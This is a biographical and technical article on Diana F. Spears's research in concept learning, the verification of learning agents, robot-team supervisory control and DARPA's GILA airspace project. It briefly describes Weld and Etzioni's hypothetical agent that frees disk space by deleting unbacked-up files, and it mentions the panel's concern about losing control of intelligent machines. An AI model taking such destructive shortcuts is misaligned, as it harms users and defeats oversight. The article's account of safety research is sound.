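# Diana F. Spears: a career in machine learning, the verification of learning agents and robot swarms

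## Who is Diana Spears, and what did the early research find?

Diana F. Spears is an American computer scientist who has worked on machine learning, methods for checking programs that learn, and the control of groups of robots. Spears's best-known contribution to AI safety is a 2000 paper, "Asimovian Adaptive Agents", on how an agent that keeps learning can show that it still obeys fixed rules. An agent here is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in response to its surroundings. An engineer can check an agent before release, but further learning changes the agent, so the earlier check may no longer hold.

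Diana Spears published under three surnames, so a search for only one will miss many of her papers. Those up to 2001, and a few from 2002, are under Diana F. Gordon. She published as Diana Gordon-Spears from about 2003 to 2006 and as Diana F. Spears from 2004 onwards. ML Anthology's page *Gordon, Diana F*, which indexes machine-learning venues, lists eight papers from 1989 to 2000. The online bibliography *Diana F. Spears* covers all three names and lists at least 47 papers from 1988 to 2012.

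### Career

The fullest account of Spears's career is a curriculum vitae last updated in October 2009 (Spears, 2009). Spears earned a BA in fine arts from the University of New Mexico in 1974, worked as a data analyst at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center from 1977 to 1980, and was then a research scientist at the federal standards institute now called NIST until 1986. An article written with D. Meyers on the equations of motion of industrial robot arms dates from those years. Spears received a master's in computer science from the University of Maryland in 1986 and a doctorate in 1990. Don Perlis, the doctoral adviser, co-wrote a 1989 paper with Spears on biased generalisation.

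From 1986 to 2001 Spears worked at the artificial intelligence centre of the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) in Washington, and led its Adaptive Systems Group in 1999–2000. All the research in this section dates from Spears's time at the NRL. The laboratory twice gave Spears its Alan Berman Research Publication Award, in 1994 for a paper on genetic algorithms and in 2001 for "Asimovian Adaptive Agents". Spears became an associate professor at the University of Wyoming in 2001 and received tenure in 2005. In May 2008 Spears left that post, became the owner of Swarmotics, a company in Laramie, and stayed on at the university as an adjunct.

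William Spears is Diana Spears's most frequent co-author. They were already writing together at NRL when Gordon and William Spears (1991) described AQ15, a program that learns rules from examples, in *Machine Learning Systems*. They later developed artificial physics, a way of steering robots by simulated forces, and edited a book on it, *Physicomimetics* (2011), signing the preface in Laramie that September. The publisher's page confirms the Wyoming professorship and lists Diana Spears as a director of Swarmotics at the time. The documented record ends with two journal articles in 2012.

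### A learner that tests its own bias

Most of the early work concerns concept learning, in which a program receives examples labelled positive or negative and has to find a general description that also fits cases it has not seen. The examples alone never determine which description to choose. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, give a toy case in which the program must learn which blocks are stable on a table. It has seen a small blue cube, which stays put, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. "Small blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these examples, but they disagree about a small blue sphere. Inductive bias is whatever makes the program prefer one description to the other.

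Marie desJardins was then at SRI International, a research institute, and the article introduced a journal issue on bias that she and Gordon had edited. They separate representational bias, the language available for writing descriptions, from procedural bias, the order in which the program tries those descriptions. They also count agreement with the examples as a bias, which Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition had excluded as obviously desirable in any learner. The wider definition matters when the data contain mistakes, because a program that must fit every example will fit the mistakes too. William Spears and Gordon had found in 1992 that a looser fit worked better on noisy data.

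They mainly propose treating the choice of a bias as a search in its own right, one level above the search for a description. At a third level, a program or its designer chooses how to search among biases. The reason is partly practical. Suppose each example has 200 features with 30 possible values apiece, and an expert knows that only 50 of the features matter. If the program stores its bias separately and explicitly, the expert tags 50 features. If the bias is built into the search code, the expert has to rewrite the code or tag the relevant descriptions one at a time, and there are $30^{50}$ of those for single examples alone.

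Making bias explicit was an old theme by then. Gordon (1989), in *Screening Hypotheses with Explicit Bias*, had already argued for its advantages, and her doctoral thesis, "Active Bias Adjustment for Incremental, Supervised Concept Learning", turned the idea into a working program called PREDICTOR. Other programs of the time could change their bias during learning, but they were poor at identifying which of their assumptions had failed. Gordon (1992), in *Queries for Bias Testing*, explains how PREDICTOR identifies them.

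The bias in question is the list of features and values that descriptions may use. The values of each feature form a tree, so that "cube" and "brick" sit below "prism". PREDICTOR can shorten the list by dropping a feature altogether or by merging the values below some point in a tree. Both moves rest on an assumption that the program can test. To drop a feature $f$, it assumes that $f$ is irrelevant, meaning that

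$$\text{class}(x[f \leftarrow w]) = \text{class}(x)$$

for every known example $x$ and every value $w$ of $f$, where $x[f \leftarrow w]$ is the same example with the value of $f$ changed to $w$. The assumption behind a merger, which Gordon calls cohesion, is the same statement restricted to the values being merged.

PREDICTOR tests these assumptions by querying an oracle, which is a person or experiment that can classify any example on request. Before making a change, the program needs few queries because it tries only one substitute value for each clause of its current descriptions. After a wrong prediction, it tests far more thoroughly, going through all the values under each suspect change until one exposes a fault. It then restores only the distinctions it needs.

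Gordon's worked example shows both tests. The program's current hypothesis is that small bricks and large spheres are positive and medium cylinders are negative. To test whether size matters, it requests a medium brick, a small sphere and a small cylinder. If these turn out to be positive, positive and negative, changing the size has made no difference, so the program drops size from the hypothesis. Later it requests a large copper brick and predicts that it will be positive, but it is negative. It then requests a small copper brick, which is positive. This shows that size does matter, so the program restores it. If the first query had been for a large copper brick, the program would have detected the mistake immediately. Gordon accepts such errors because a more rigorous test would need more queries. As a partial remedy, PREDICTOR treats four correct predictions in a row as a sign of "complacency"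 and starts looking for counterexamples.

The saving can be very large. Take $F$ features, $D$ clauses, value trees of depth $d$ with $b$ branches at each node, and $W$ wrong predictions along the way. The number of queries that PREDICTOR uses to test its bias is at most of the order of

$$F D d + W F b^{d}.$$

A learner that does not test its bias may, in the worst case, have to see all $b^{dF}$ possible examples. With ten features, four clauses, $b = d = 2$ and five wrong predictions ($W = 5$), that is just over a million examples, while the formula for PREDICTOR gives 280. $W$ stays small if most features are irrelevant, but it can grow enough to eliminate PREDICTOR's advantage if most of them matter.

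The experiments came out the same way. When the concept was simple compared with the language of the examples, PREDICTOR learned it about ten times faster than IACL, the learner Gordon had built it on, and also beat versions of two standard programs, ID3 and AQ. When most distinctions mattered, it did worse than its rivals. The method also assumes examples without errors and needs an oracle that can answer safely. Gordon remarks that one can reasonably test whether small doses of vitamin C cure a cold, but not whether a new chemical weapon kills people. This safety requirement matters for any learner that would have to find out by experiment which of its actions are dangerous.

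### Evolving the rules

PREDICTOR has a fixed policy of simplifying the language whenever it can. Kenneth De Jong, William Spears and Gordon tried a learner with much less built in, an evolutionary algorithm, which searches by changing candidate solutions at random and keeping those that score well. Genetic algorithms are evolutionary algorithms that usually represent each candidate as a string of symbols and produce new candidates by altering single symbols and by splicing two good strings together.

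De Jong and William Spears had built the first version of the program, GABIL, without Gordon. Their paper *Learning Concept Classification Rules Using Genetic Algorithms* reported preliminary results in which GABIL was competitive with two decision-tree learners, ID5R and C4.5, as the concepts became more complex. Gordon joined them on *Using Genetic Algorithms for Concept Learning* (1993), which developed the program further.

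GABIL represents a rule as a row of bits, one for each value of each feature, with a 1 wherever the rule permits that value. If size can be small, medium or large and shape can be cube or sphere, then 110 10 means "small or medium, and a cube". If all the bits for a feature are 1s, that feature doesn't affect the rule. Each candidate is a set of any number of these rules joined end to end, and its score is the square of the percentage of examples it classifies correctly. The scheme doesn't favour short descriptions or particular features, so its built-in bias is slight.

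The three authors then added some bias back as optional operations on the bits. One operation turns a single 0 into a 1, so that a rule allows one more value. Another fills in all the bits under a feature, so that the rule ignores the feature, which is a new form of the step PREDICTOR used most. Extra bits on each candidate switch these operations on or off. These bits evolve along with the rules, so the program adjusts its bias while it learns, without an oracle.

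De Jong and colleagues compared GABIL with AQ14, C4.5, ID5R and IACL on a variety of target concepts, and argued that GABIL was more robust. Learners with a strong built-in bias did well on concepts that suited it and badly on others, while GABIL, which had very little bias, did reasonably well across the range. Their design supports this claim, which is weaker than saying that GABIL beats every specialized learner on the concepts that suit it. PREDICTOR, by contrast, had been very fast on problems that suited it but poor on others.

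### Must every gain be paid for?

Results like these raise the suspicion that a learner that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Schaffer (1994) proved a version of this in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*. The paper shows that the difference between a learner's accuracy on unseen examples and chance accuracy, summed over every concept that could be the right one, is zero for every learner, whatever its bias.

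In the blocks example, the program has seen the blue cube and the red sphere and must guess whether the blue sphere is stable. Exactly half of the logically possible concepts that fit the first two blocks make it stable. Guessing by shape is right for one half of these concepts and guessing by colour for the other, so the two methods do equally well across all of them.

Rao, Gordon and William Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted the proof and disputed its relevance. Schaffer's sum gives every concept the same weight, however likely or unlikely it is to occur. They proposed weighting each concept $c$ by its probability:

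$$E[G] = \sum_{c} P(c)\, G(c),$$

where $G(c)$ is the learner's performance above chance when $c$ is the true concept. If a world in which round things roll has probability 0.8, the program that goes by shape is right about the blue sphere 80 per cent of the time, which is 0.3 above chance. The program that goes by colour is 0.3 below. The expected figure balances out for all learners only if the probabilities have certain symmetries, a uniformly random universe being the obvious case, and Rao and colleagues saw no reason to assume in advance that the actual universe has them.

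This is a good answer to the pessimistic reading of Schaffer because it shows that one learner can be better than another in the actual world. It leaves open the hard question of which learner is better, since it does not supply $P(c)$. In the same year, Gordon and desJardins drew the practical conclusion that researchers should map the kinds of problem on which each bias does well. Webb (1996), in *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance*, took as a premise that real learning tasks differ from the set of all possible ones, and credited Rao and colleagues with the reason. He then asked whether a preference for simple descriptions helps on real tasks.

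### From concepts to agents

Alongside her work on concepts, Gordon did a smaller amount of research on programs that learn how to act. It dealt with reactive plans, which are sets of rules that tie what an agent senses at the moment to what it does next. In 1990, she and John Grefenstette, a colleague at NRL, published a paper on explaining reactive plans that a program had learned from experience. In 1991, she published two papers alone on making such plans more accurate, more general and easier for people to understand. A plan learned by trial and error has no author who can explain what each rule is for, as a person who writes a plan generally can. Gordon was already concerned with making learned plans understandable some years before her papers on safety.

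Devika Subramanian was Gordon's main collaborator on her next projects. In 1993 they built a learner that used high-level advice from a person to set the starting rules for a genetic algorithm, which could then change them. Between 1996 and 1998 they modelled how people learn a navigation task.

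## How can an agent that keeps learning be held to fixed rules?

Understanding an agent's learned plan is of little use if the agent may later change it. By the late 1990s, Gordon was working on proofs that an agent would still obey its rules after learning. *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (Gordon, 1998) introduced the central idea, a kind of learning step that provably cannot make an agent break a rule it already obeys. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) applied this idea to agents that run indefinitely, and also showed how to recheck an agent quickly after learning steps without such a proof.

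### From Asimov's law to a testable rule

The name comes from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) urged researchers to find practical ways to make real agents obey it. One of their examples is a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

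Their own proposal was a planner that checks every action against a list of constraints before adding it to the plan. If one constraint is never to delete a file without a backup, the agent has to archive the file first or find another way to free disk space. If it can do neither, it refuses the order. The method does not address learning, and it makes the strong assumptions that the agent knows the initial state of the world completely, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly the predicted effect.

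Gordon extended the appeal to agents that learn. She accepted that the First Law is too general to program directly, so someone must first turn it into rules precise enough to test, such as "Never delete a user's file", which she called properties. A plan satisfies a property only if every sequence of actions the plan allows obeys the rule. She defined an "Asimovian" agent as one that can work out reasonably quickly whether the properties its user chose still hold after it has learned something. The definition does not mention harm to people, so how well such an agent protects anyone depends on which properties the user chooses.

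A designer writes the agent's first plan, or an evolutionary algorithm produces one in simulation. The designer verifies the plan and repairs any faults before releasing the agent. In the field, the agent makes one small change to its plan at a time as conditions shift. After each change it checks the plan again, which Gordon calls reverification. If the new plan breaks a rule, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan in some other way, and then carries on.

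Both checks use model checking, an automatic, exhaustive search of a finite model. The search shows either that the rule holds or gives an example of a sequence that breaks it. Engineers had already used the technique on a system for protecting buildings from earthquakes and found a mistake that would have made the shaking worse. The search can be slow because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents, and an agent in the field may have to repeat it after every change.

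### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's running example is a simplified planetary mission. A far rover (F) collects samples, and an intermediary rover (I) carries them to a lander (L), which transmits data to Earth. Each has a finite-state automaton (FSA) plan, a finite set of states with conditions for moving between them. The lander has three states. In its transmitting state it may transmit or pause, in its pausing state it can only pause, and in its receiving state it can only receive. Its next state depends on its own action and on what rover I has just done.

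The plan specifies which actions the agent may take in each state, and the agent chooses among them. A property that holds for the plan therefore holds whatever the agent chooses.

To check rules that involve more than one agent, Gordon merges the individual plans into a combined plan. Each of its states is a combination of the agents' individual states, so here it has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. It allows a joint step only if each agent's plan allows that agent's part of the step. For example, suppose rover F is in its collecting state, rover I is in its receiving state and the lander, L, is in its transmitting state. If F delivers, I receives and L transmits, both rovers move to their delivering states and the lander moves to its receiving state.

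Two rules apply to the mission:

$$P1 = \Box\,\neg(\text{I-deliver} \wedge \text{L-transmit})$$

$$P2 = \Box\,(\text{F-deliver} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{L-receive})$$

The box ($\Box$) means "at every step" and the diamond ($\Diamond$) means "eventually". P1 is an Invariance property, with the form $\Box\neg p$, meaning that some action or combination of actions $p$ never happens. Under P1, rover I must never deliver new data while the lander is sending old data to Earth. P2 is a Response property, with the form $\Box(p \rightarrow \Diamond q)$, meaning that a trigger $p$ is always eventually followed by a response $q$. Under P2, whenever rover F has delivered, the lander must eventually receive.

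Even with plans this small, it is hard to tell by eye whether the combination obeys both rules, but Gordon's model checker confirmed that it does. To check an Invariance property, the program visits every state the agents can reach and looks for a forbidden action there. To check a Response property, it looks for a loop that the agents could repeat forever after the trigger without the response happening. Searching for loops is enough because a plan with finitely many states can run forever only by repeating some of them.

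### Which changes are safe?

Now the lander's transmitter breaks, and the lander deletes the transmit action from its plan. Gordon proves that this change needs no new check. Write $\mathcal{L}(S)$ for the set of all action sequences that a plan $S$ allows, and $S'$ for the plan after the change. Deleting an action can remove sequences but cannot create any, so

$$\mathcal{L}(S') \subseteq \mathcal{L}(S).$$

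If every sequence in the larger set obeyed a rule, so does every sequence in the smaller one.

The argument works for any property, even a rule that every trigger must get a response. If an agent deletes a step between a trigger and its response, the sequences that used that step disappear. The remaining sequences all obeyed the rule before the deletion, so no trigger goes unanswered.

Gordon calls this kind of change a safe machine learning operator (SML), meaning one proven in advance never to break a property the plan already satisfied. Safe changes can still make a plan useless. After enough deletions it may allow no sequences at all, and an empty plan satisfies every property. The learner therefore has to check separately that its plan is useful, and Gordon was still developing an efficient way to do that.

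Adding an action or a transition to a plan is risky because, unlike a deletion, it may allow sequences that nobody has checked, and one of them may contain a forbidden action.

Many useful changes move an action from one transition to another that starts from the same state. For instance, if rover I gets stuck at the lander, it can change its plan so that the actions that used to take it back to its receiving state now keep it where it is. If the second transition leads to a state that was already reachable, the change makes no new action possible. An Invariance property depends only on which actions can occur, so it still holds. If the change makes a new state reachable, the property may no longer hold.

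Response properties depend on the order of actions as well, and even the milder kind of change can break them. In Gordon's counterexample, the rule is that $a$ must eventually lead to $d$. After doing $b$, the agent is in a state where it can stay by repeating $e$ or move towards $d$ by doing $a$. Learning then changes the plan so that doing $a$ leaves the agent in the same state instead. No new action has become possible, but the plan now allows the sequence $b, a, a, a, \ldots$, in which $d$ never occurs.

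The Invariance guarantee also fails when several agents learn separately, each with its own plan. Suppose the lander changes its plan so that it stays in its transmitting state in cases where it used to move to its receiving state. Within the lander's own plan, this is one of the harmless changes. In the joint step described above, F delivers, I receives and L transmits. Rover I still moves to its delivering state, but the lander now stays in its transmitting state, and the agents could not reach this combination before. There rover I can only deliver and the lander may transmit, which P1 forbids. Of the changes that Gordon studied, only deletions and other restrictions keep their guarantee when agents learn separately. After any other change, one agent with enough computing power, such as the lander, has to collect the plans, combine them and check the result.

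### Checking only what has changed

Gordon's general method for that check, incremental reverification, avoids starting from scratch. It restarts the search at the states that learning has affected and follows the changed transition first, because nothing earlier in the plan is different. She also gives two much simpler tests for cases where there is only one plan, used by a single agent or shared by all the agents, and the learner has allowed extra actions on an existing transition.

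Let $z$ be the set of actions that the learner adds to a transition. For an Invariance property $\Box\neg p$, the test checks whether $z$ contains any of the forbidden actions $p$. If the rule forbids $e$, and the learner has just allowed $c$ where the plan used to allow only $a$, the test only has to check that $c$ is not $e$. This is enough because the transition still leads to the same state, and everything the agent can do from there has already passed the original check. If the agent can never reach the transition, the change passes automatically. A change passes the test if and only if it is safe.

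The Response test first rejects any new action that is itself a trigger. It then checks the old actions on the transition. If all of them were responses, an earlier trigger may have depended on them, so the new actions must all be responses too. If at least one old action was not a response, the plan already met the rule without requiring a response at that point, so the new actions cannot break it.

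For example, if the rule is that $a$ must lead to $d$, a plan might allow the sequence $a, b, b, d$. If the learner then allows $c$ as an alternative to $d$, the agent might do $a, b, b, c$ and never reach $d$, so the test rejects the change. The test doesn't examine the rest of the plan, where $d$ may well come later, so it can raise false alarms, but it never passes a change that breaks the rule.

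### How fast were the checks?

Gordon timed these methods on randomly generated plans for three agents with 12 possible joint actions. Each agent's plan had 25 or 45 states, so the larger combined plans had $45^3 = 91{,}125$ states. She ran every algorithm 30 times at each size, six times for each of five properties.

The best-known figure is a "½-billion-fold" speedup. With 45-state plans, the Response test took about 0.000006 seconds and the full check about 2,871 seconds (48 minutes). But this comparison favors the Response test. The full check was slow because it found 12,553 violations per run on average, and each one triggered another search. In the other experiment, where learning happened to cause no violations, the same search took about 0.18 seconds on plans of the same size, after 0.59 seconds to build the combined plan. Against those times, the Response test would be about 130,000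 times faster.

The quick test produced a single yes or no, while the full check continued until it had found every violation. An agent that only needs to know whether to keep a change could stop the full check at the first violation.

The quick test was often wrong, too. Gordon reports that 33 per cent of its predictions were false alarms at 25 states and 50 per cent at 45. It rejected about 22 of the 30 changes at each size, so roughly 15 of the rejections at the larger size were unnecessary. She argues that an agent can tolerate this because it could try a long series of changes in the time that one full check takes. That is reasonable if one change is about as good as another, but less so if the agent needs a particular change to work around a broken part. She also suggests running a slower check whenever the quick test rejects a change, which in this experiment would have meant running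 it for nearly three changes in four.

These false-alarm rates may not carry over to real plans. Gordon left all the triggers out of the random plans to make sure that they satisfied the Response properties at the start. Without triggers, a missing response does not violate these properties, so any rejection for that reason had to be a false alarm.

The Invariance results are less spectacular but more convincing. With 45-state plans, the simple test took about 0.000002 seconds and the full check took 0.21, so the simple test was around 100,000 times faster, and it cannot raise false alarms. The general incremental method also did well on Invariance properties when each agent had its own plan, rebuilding the combined plan in 0.0006 seconds instead of 0.19 and checking it in 0.0005 seconds instead of 0.21. For Response properties, it rebuilt the plan about 330 times faster but only halved the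 search time, from 0.18 to 0.09 seconds. In the experiment with thousands of violations, it saved about 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

Gordon also programmed the rover mission, with agents that take turns evolving their plans, and a board game in which one player keeps improving its strategy. She reports significant speedups for the rovers but gives no figures.

### What the guarantee leaves out

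The cycle includes repair, but Gordon offers no method for it. If a change breaks a rule, the only option she works out is to try another change. Garrone (2026), in *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision*, has since tried repairing rule-based controllers automatically by adding, deleting or reprioritising one of their rules, but retests the repaired controller in simulation and does not prove it correct. Gordon's fast checks also assume that the agent makes one change at a time, and she left open whether they would still save time after a batch of changes.

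Gordon's plans contain no probabilities, so a property can require that something never happens, but not that it happens less than once in a million steps. Some model checkers do handle probabilities, and *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) applies one to lists of rules written by a language model. Her properties also cannot set deadlines. P2 requires the lander to receive eventually, however long the samples have been waiting.

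The hardest task is still to decide which properties would express Asimov's laws, and Gordon leaves most of it to future work. "Never delete a user's file" is easy to check because deleting a file is an action that a plan can name. Whether an action harms a person often depends on circumstances that do not appear in the plan. The First Law's clause on inaction is harder still. A Response property has the right form for a duty to act, but someone has to list the triggers in advance. Weld and Etzioni had already warned that an agent that looks for every danger it might prevent could spend all its time looking and do no useful work. Gordon-Spears returned to the subject in *Asimov's Laws* (2003), starting this time from commercial and military decision-makers' distrust of fully autonomous agents.

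## What did Spears do about AI safety after 2000, and what became of the idea?

Gordon's work in 2000 dealt with changes that an agent chooses to make. A robot team can also change because a member breaks down, and the team cannot reject that as it could a bad learning step. From 2000 to 2004 she wrote six papers with Kiriakos Kiriakidis on keeping a team within its rules when its make-up changes. At the University of Wyoming, under the name Diana Spears, she then worked on determining what the rules are, a task the 2000 method had left to people.

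### A supervisor for a changing team

Kiriakidis and Gordon used supervisory control, a branch of control theory that Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s. An engineer describes the robot team as a finite-state automaton, much like Gordon's combined plan, and adds a second automaton called the supervisor. The supervisor tracks what has happened and, at each point, disables some of the events that could come next. The robots can choose any of the rest.

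The supervisor can switch off only controllable events, such as a robot starting a delivery. A breakdown is uncontrollable. Let $K$ be the set of event sequences that the rules permit, counting unfinished ones, $L$ the set that the robots could actually produce, and $\Sigma_u$ the uncontrollable events. A supervisor can enforce the rules only if

$$s \in K,\quad u \in \Sigma_u,\quad su \in L \;\Rightarrow\; su \in K.$$

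In words, if the team has followed the rules so far, any uncontrollable event that can happen next must leave the team still within them. A supervisor can't enforce "rover I never breaks down", because a breakdown is uncontrollable, but it can enforce P1, the rule that rover I never delivers while the lander transmits, as long as it can block at least one of those two actions.

Gordon-Spears and Kiriakidis (2004), in *Reconfigurable robot teams*, applied this theory to teams of land, air and underwater robots whose members may go offline. The supervisor controls the team only through controllable events, but uncontrollable events change the supervisor's own structure. When a robot drops out, the old supervisor no longer fits the team, so the method uses learning to adapt it and verification to make sure that the team follows the rules again.

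The rover mission shows why the check is necessary. Losing a robot resembles a deletion, since a broken robot does nothing, but Gordon's proof that deletions are always safe assumes that the agents still follow their combined plan. Suppose that rover F has just delivered its samples when rover I breaks down. The lander will never receive the samples, which violates P2, although no robot has done anything forbidden. A new supervisor could prevent later failures of this kind by stopping F from delivering at all. P2 would then hold only because the mission had stopped, so the team would do better to find F another route to the lander.

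A supervisor that works by disabling events is also better suited to Invariance properties than to Response properties, because it can prevent actions but cannot make a robot perform them.

### Learning the rules from an expert

Spears's next safety project was part of the Generalized Integrated Learning Architecture (GILA), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded from 2006 to 2008. A Lockheed-Martin researcher led GILA, and Wyoming's share of the funding was $550,000, according to Spears's curriculum vitae.

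GILA's task was to manage military airspace. Planners reserve blocks of air for particular aircraft, missions and times. When new requests come in, an airspace manager shifts the blocks in position, altitude or time until none overlap, while disturbing the missions as little as possible. People take many years to master this. DARPA allowed GILA to learn from just one expert's worked example, with very little background knowledge.

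Three planning programs learned from the example. One learned sequences of steps, another learned what the expert seemed to be trying to minimize, and the third stored conflicts and their solutions. A central program, the executive, divided each new problem among them and merged their proposals into one plan. Researchers at Wyoming, Illinois and Maryland built another component that learned safety constraints from the same example and checked plans against them.

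These constraints are limits that depend on the mission, such as the maximum altitude for a fighter's airspace or the minimum distance between two airspaces. An expert might keep an aircraft lower than usual, for example, because the enemy has surface-to-air missiles. The aircraft's physical limits are separate, and the designers supplied them. People also supplied templates for the constraints, such as one for a fighter's maximum altitude, and the program had to learn the numbers.

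In their 2007 paper *Learning Constraints via Demonstration for Safe Planning*, Kuter, Levine and colleagues started with the simplest method, which records the lowest and highest values the expert uses. If the expert sets the minimum altitude of an airspace called F4 to 34,000 feet and later to 25,000, the program treats anything from 25,000 to 34,000 as acceptable. With so few examples, this range is likely to be too narrow, because the expert may never have needed the other safe values.

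Their second method is Bayesian: it starts with a broad estimate of each limit and revises it with every example. It assumes that the expert never breaks a limit and is equally likely to place a new airspace anywhere within the limits. If the floor is $l$, the ceiling is $u$ and the expert has chosen the altitudes $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, then

$$P(l,u \mid x_1,\ldots,x_n) \propto \frac{P(l,u)}{(u-l)^n}$$

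as long as every $x_i$ lies between $l$ and $u$. Otherwise the probability is zero.

In one of their examples, the true limits are 25,000 and 40,000 feet, and the expert's first five choices range from 25,278 to 37,321. If the floor is known, each choice shifts the odds towards a ceiling of 40,000 feet over one of 50,000 by a factor of 25/15, so five choices shift them by a factor of about 13. An expert who was free to go up to 50,000 feet would probably have gone above 40,000 by then. The program can therefore learn a limit without seeing anyone break it.

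The user can also decide how cautious the program should be. For a chosen risk $\varepsilon$, it reports the ceiling $z$ for which

$$P(u < z) = \varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the true ceiling has a 5 per cent chance of being lower than the reported one. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the method again allows only what the expert has already done. These figures are right only if the assumptions about the expert are right, including the strong assumption that experts never make mistakes. One careless choice above the true ceiling would give that ceiling a probability of zero, and no number of later examples could raise that probability.

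### Checking the planners' proposals

*Learning and Verification of Safety Parameters for Airspace Deconfliction* (Rebguns, Green and colleagues, 2009) describes how the finished component checked plans and how well it worked. The same five researchers published their final account in *Learning and Verifying Safety Constraints for Planners in a Knowledge-Impoverished System* (Levine, Kuter and colleagues, 2012). The test results below come from the 2009 manuscript.

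The planners could use the learned limits while they worked, but each might solve only part of a problem, and two acceptable parts can clash once the executive merges them. Gordon had found the same difficulty in 2000 with agents that learn separately. The checker therefore applies the merged plan to a copy of the airspace and gives each limit a score, the expected degree of violation. For a minimum altitude, the score before scaling is

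$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max(0,\; x - v),$$

where $v$ is the altitude in the plan and $x$ runs over the values that the true minimum might have.

Suppose a plan sets F4's minimum altitude at 34,000 feet. The program gives a probability of 0.125 to a true minimum of 36,000 feet, and all the other possible values are below 34,000. The plan would be 2,000 feet too low in the first case and acceptable in the others, so the expected violation is 0.125 × 2,000 = 250 feet. The checker converts this to 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1.

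The executive discards proposals that score above a threshold set by human experts. If the final plan still has unacceptable violations, the executive works out which planners to blame and the planners try again, until GILA finds an acceptable plan or runs out of time. *Inferring and Applying Safety Constraints to Guide an Ensemble of Planners* (Rebguns, Green and colleagues, 2008) had examined ways to divide the blame, including experiments to find out which planner was responsible.

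Scores make it possible to deal with the worst violations first, but they can also make a serious violation look minor. When a rule combines several limits that must all hold, the checker averages their scores. If a plan badly breaks one of ten limits and respects the other nine, the average is only a tenth of the score for the broken limit. In Gordon's 2000 method, a single violation was enough to fail a plan.

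### Did the learned constraints help?

DARPA's team of airspace experts compared GILA with twelve novice airspace managers who had received the same information. GILA's mean score was 92 per cent and the novices' was 90.6. Because this tested the whole system, Rebguns and colleagues ran GILA with and without the safety component to measure its effect. They used five combinations of three scenarios, and in each combination GILA learned from one scenario and solved another. A typical run had 20 to 30 new airspaces and 10 to 15 conflicts.

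They measured how closely GILA's choices matched an expert's. The score is the number of airspaces that both moved, divided by the number that either moved:

| | With safety component | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Airspaces that GILA and the expert both moved | 30 | 27 |
| Airspaces that only GILA moved | 18 | 20 |
| Airspaces that only the expert moved | 22 | 25 |
| Score | 0.429 | 0.375 |
| Score if the kind of move must match too | 0.293 | 0.265 |

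The improvement is small. With the component, GILA matched three more of the expert's 52 moves, and Rebguns and colleagues report no test of statistical significance. The score also measures similarity to an expert, not safety. A plan can differ from the expert's without breaking any limits, or match it almost everywhere and break an important one. A count of violations with and without the component would have been better evidence, but they don't give one.

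Numerical limits also don't capture the expert's reasons. Kuter and colleagues describe an expert who moves a fighter's airspace to resolve a conflict, then moves a tanker's airspace, which had no conflict, because the tanker has to stay near the fighter to refuel it. They planned to give the program some knowledge of what each airspace is for so that it could work out such connections, but had not yet built this part in 2007.

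With her 2000 method, Gordon could prove that every sequence of actions a plan allowed would obey a rule, but only after people had stated the rule exactly. GILA could work with limits nobody had written down, although people still had to decide what kinds of limit to look for. But it estimated those limits from very few examples and then checked one proposed plan at a time.

### Workshops and a short paper on Asimov's laws

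From 2000 to 2002, while this research was going on, Spears was on the organising committee of the Formal Approaches to Agent-Based Systems (FAABS) workshops at NASA's Goddard centre. The workshops dealt with the same questions as the research. The bibliography *Diana F. Spears* lists two panel discussions from the first workshop, one on future directions and the other on empirical versus formal methods. The workshops led to a book, *Agent Technology from a Formal Perspective* (2006), which she co-edited with Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues. Her chapter is titled "Assuring the behavior of adaptive agents".

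Spears also helped organise a 2002 symposium on "Safe Learning Agents" for AAAI, the main American scientific society for artificial intelligence. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter presented "User-agent value alignment" there. "Alignment" is now the usual word for making an AI system's aims match those of the people it serves. David Musliner's symposium paper was about safe learning in critical missions where time is short. Shortage of time was also the reason for Gordon's fast checks.

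Spears cited both papers in *Asimov's Laws*, her short contribution to the second FAABS workshop, where she asks what researchers can do about decision-makers' distrust of autonomous agents. She begins with the ethical point that researchers owe the public "a sense of responsibility" for the kinds of machine they put into the world. Her references include Weld and Etzioni's paper on the First Law, a reply to it by David Pynadath and Milind Tambe, and Peter Turney's 1991 article "Controlling super-intelligent machines". Spears evidently knew of the more speculative worry about machines cleverer than people, though a citation doesn't show what she thought of it.

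In 2006, DARPA invited Spears to a workshop on "Trustable Deployed Adaptive Systems", and she co-chaired a workshop on safety and security in systems of many agents. In October 2009, she still listed "safe learning" among her main research interests.

### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 the president of AAAI, by then the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. According to AAAI, the panel was to consider what successes AI might have and when, and how society should prepare for them. It was to examine fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and economic, legal and ethical questions. It was also to consider whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should restrict what autonomous systems do.

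Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired the panel. Its 25 members included Spears; Oren Etzioni, co-author of the paper on the First Law; and Tom Mitchell, whose definition of bias Spears and desJardins had widened in 1995. After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 members, including Spears, met at Asilomar in California on 21–22 February 2009. The chairs had chosen the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

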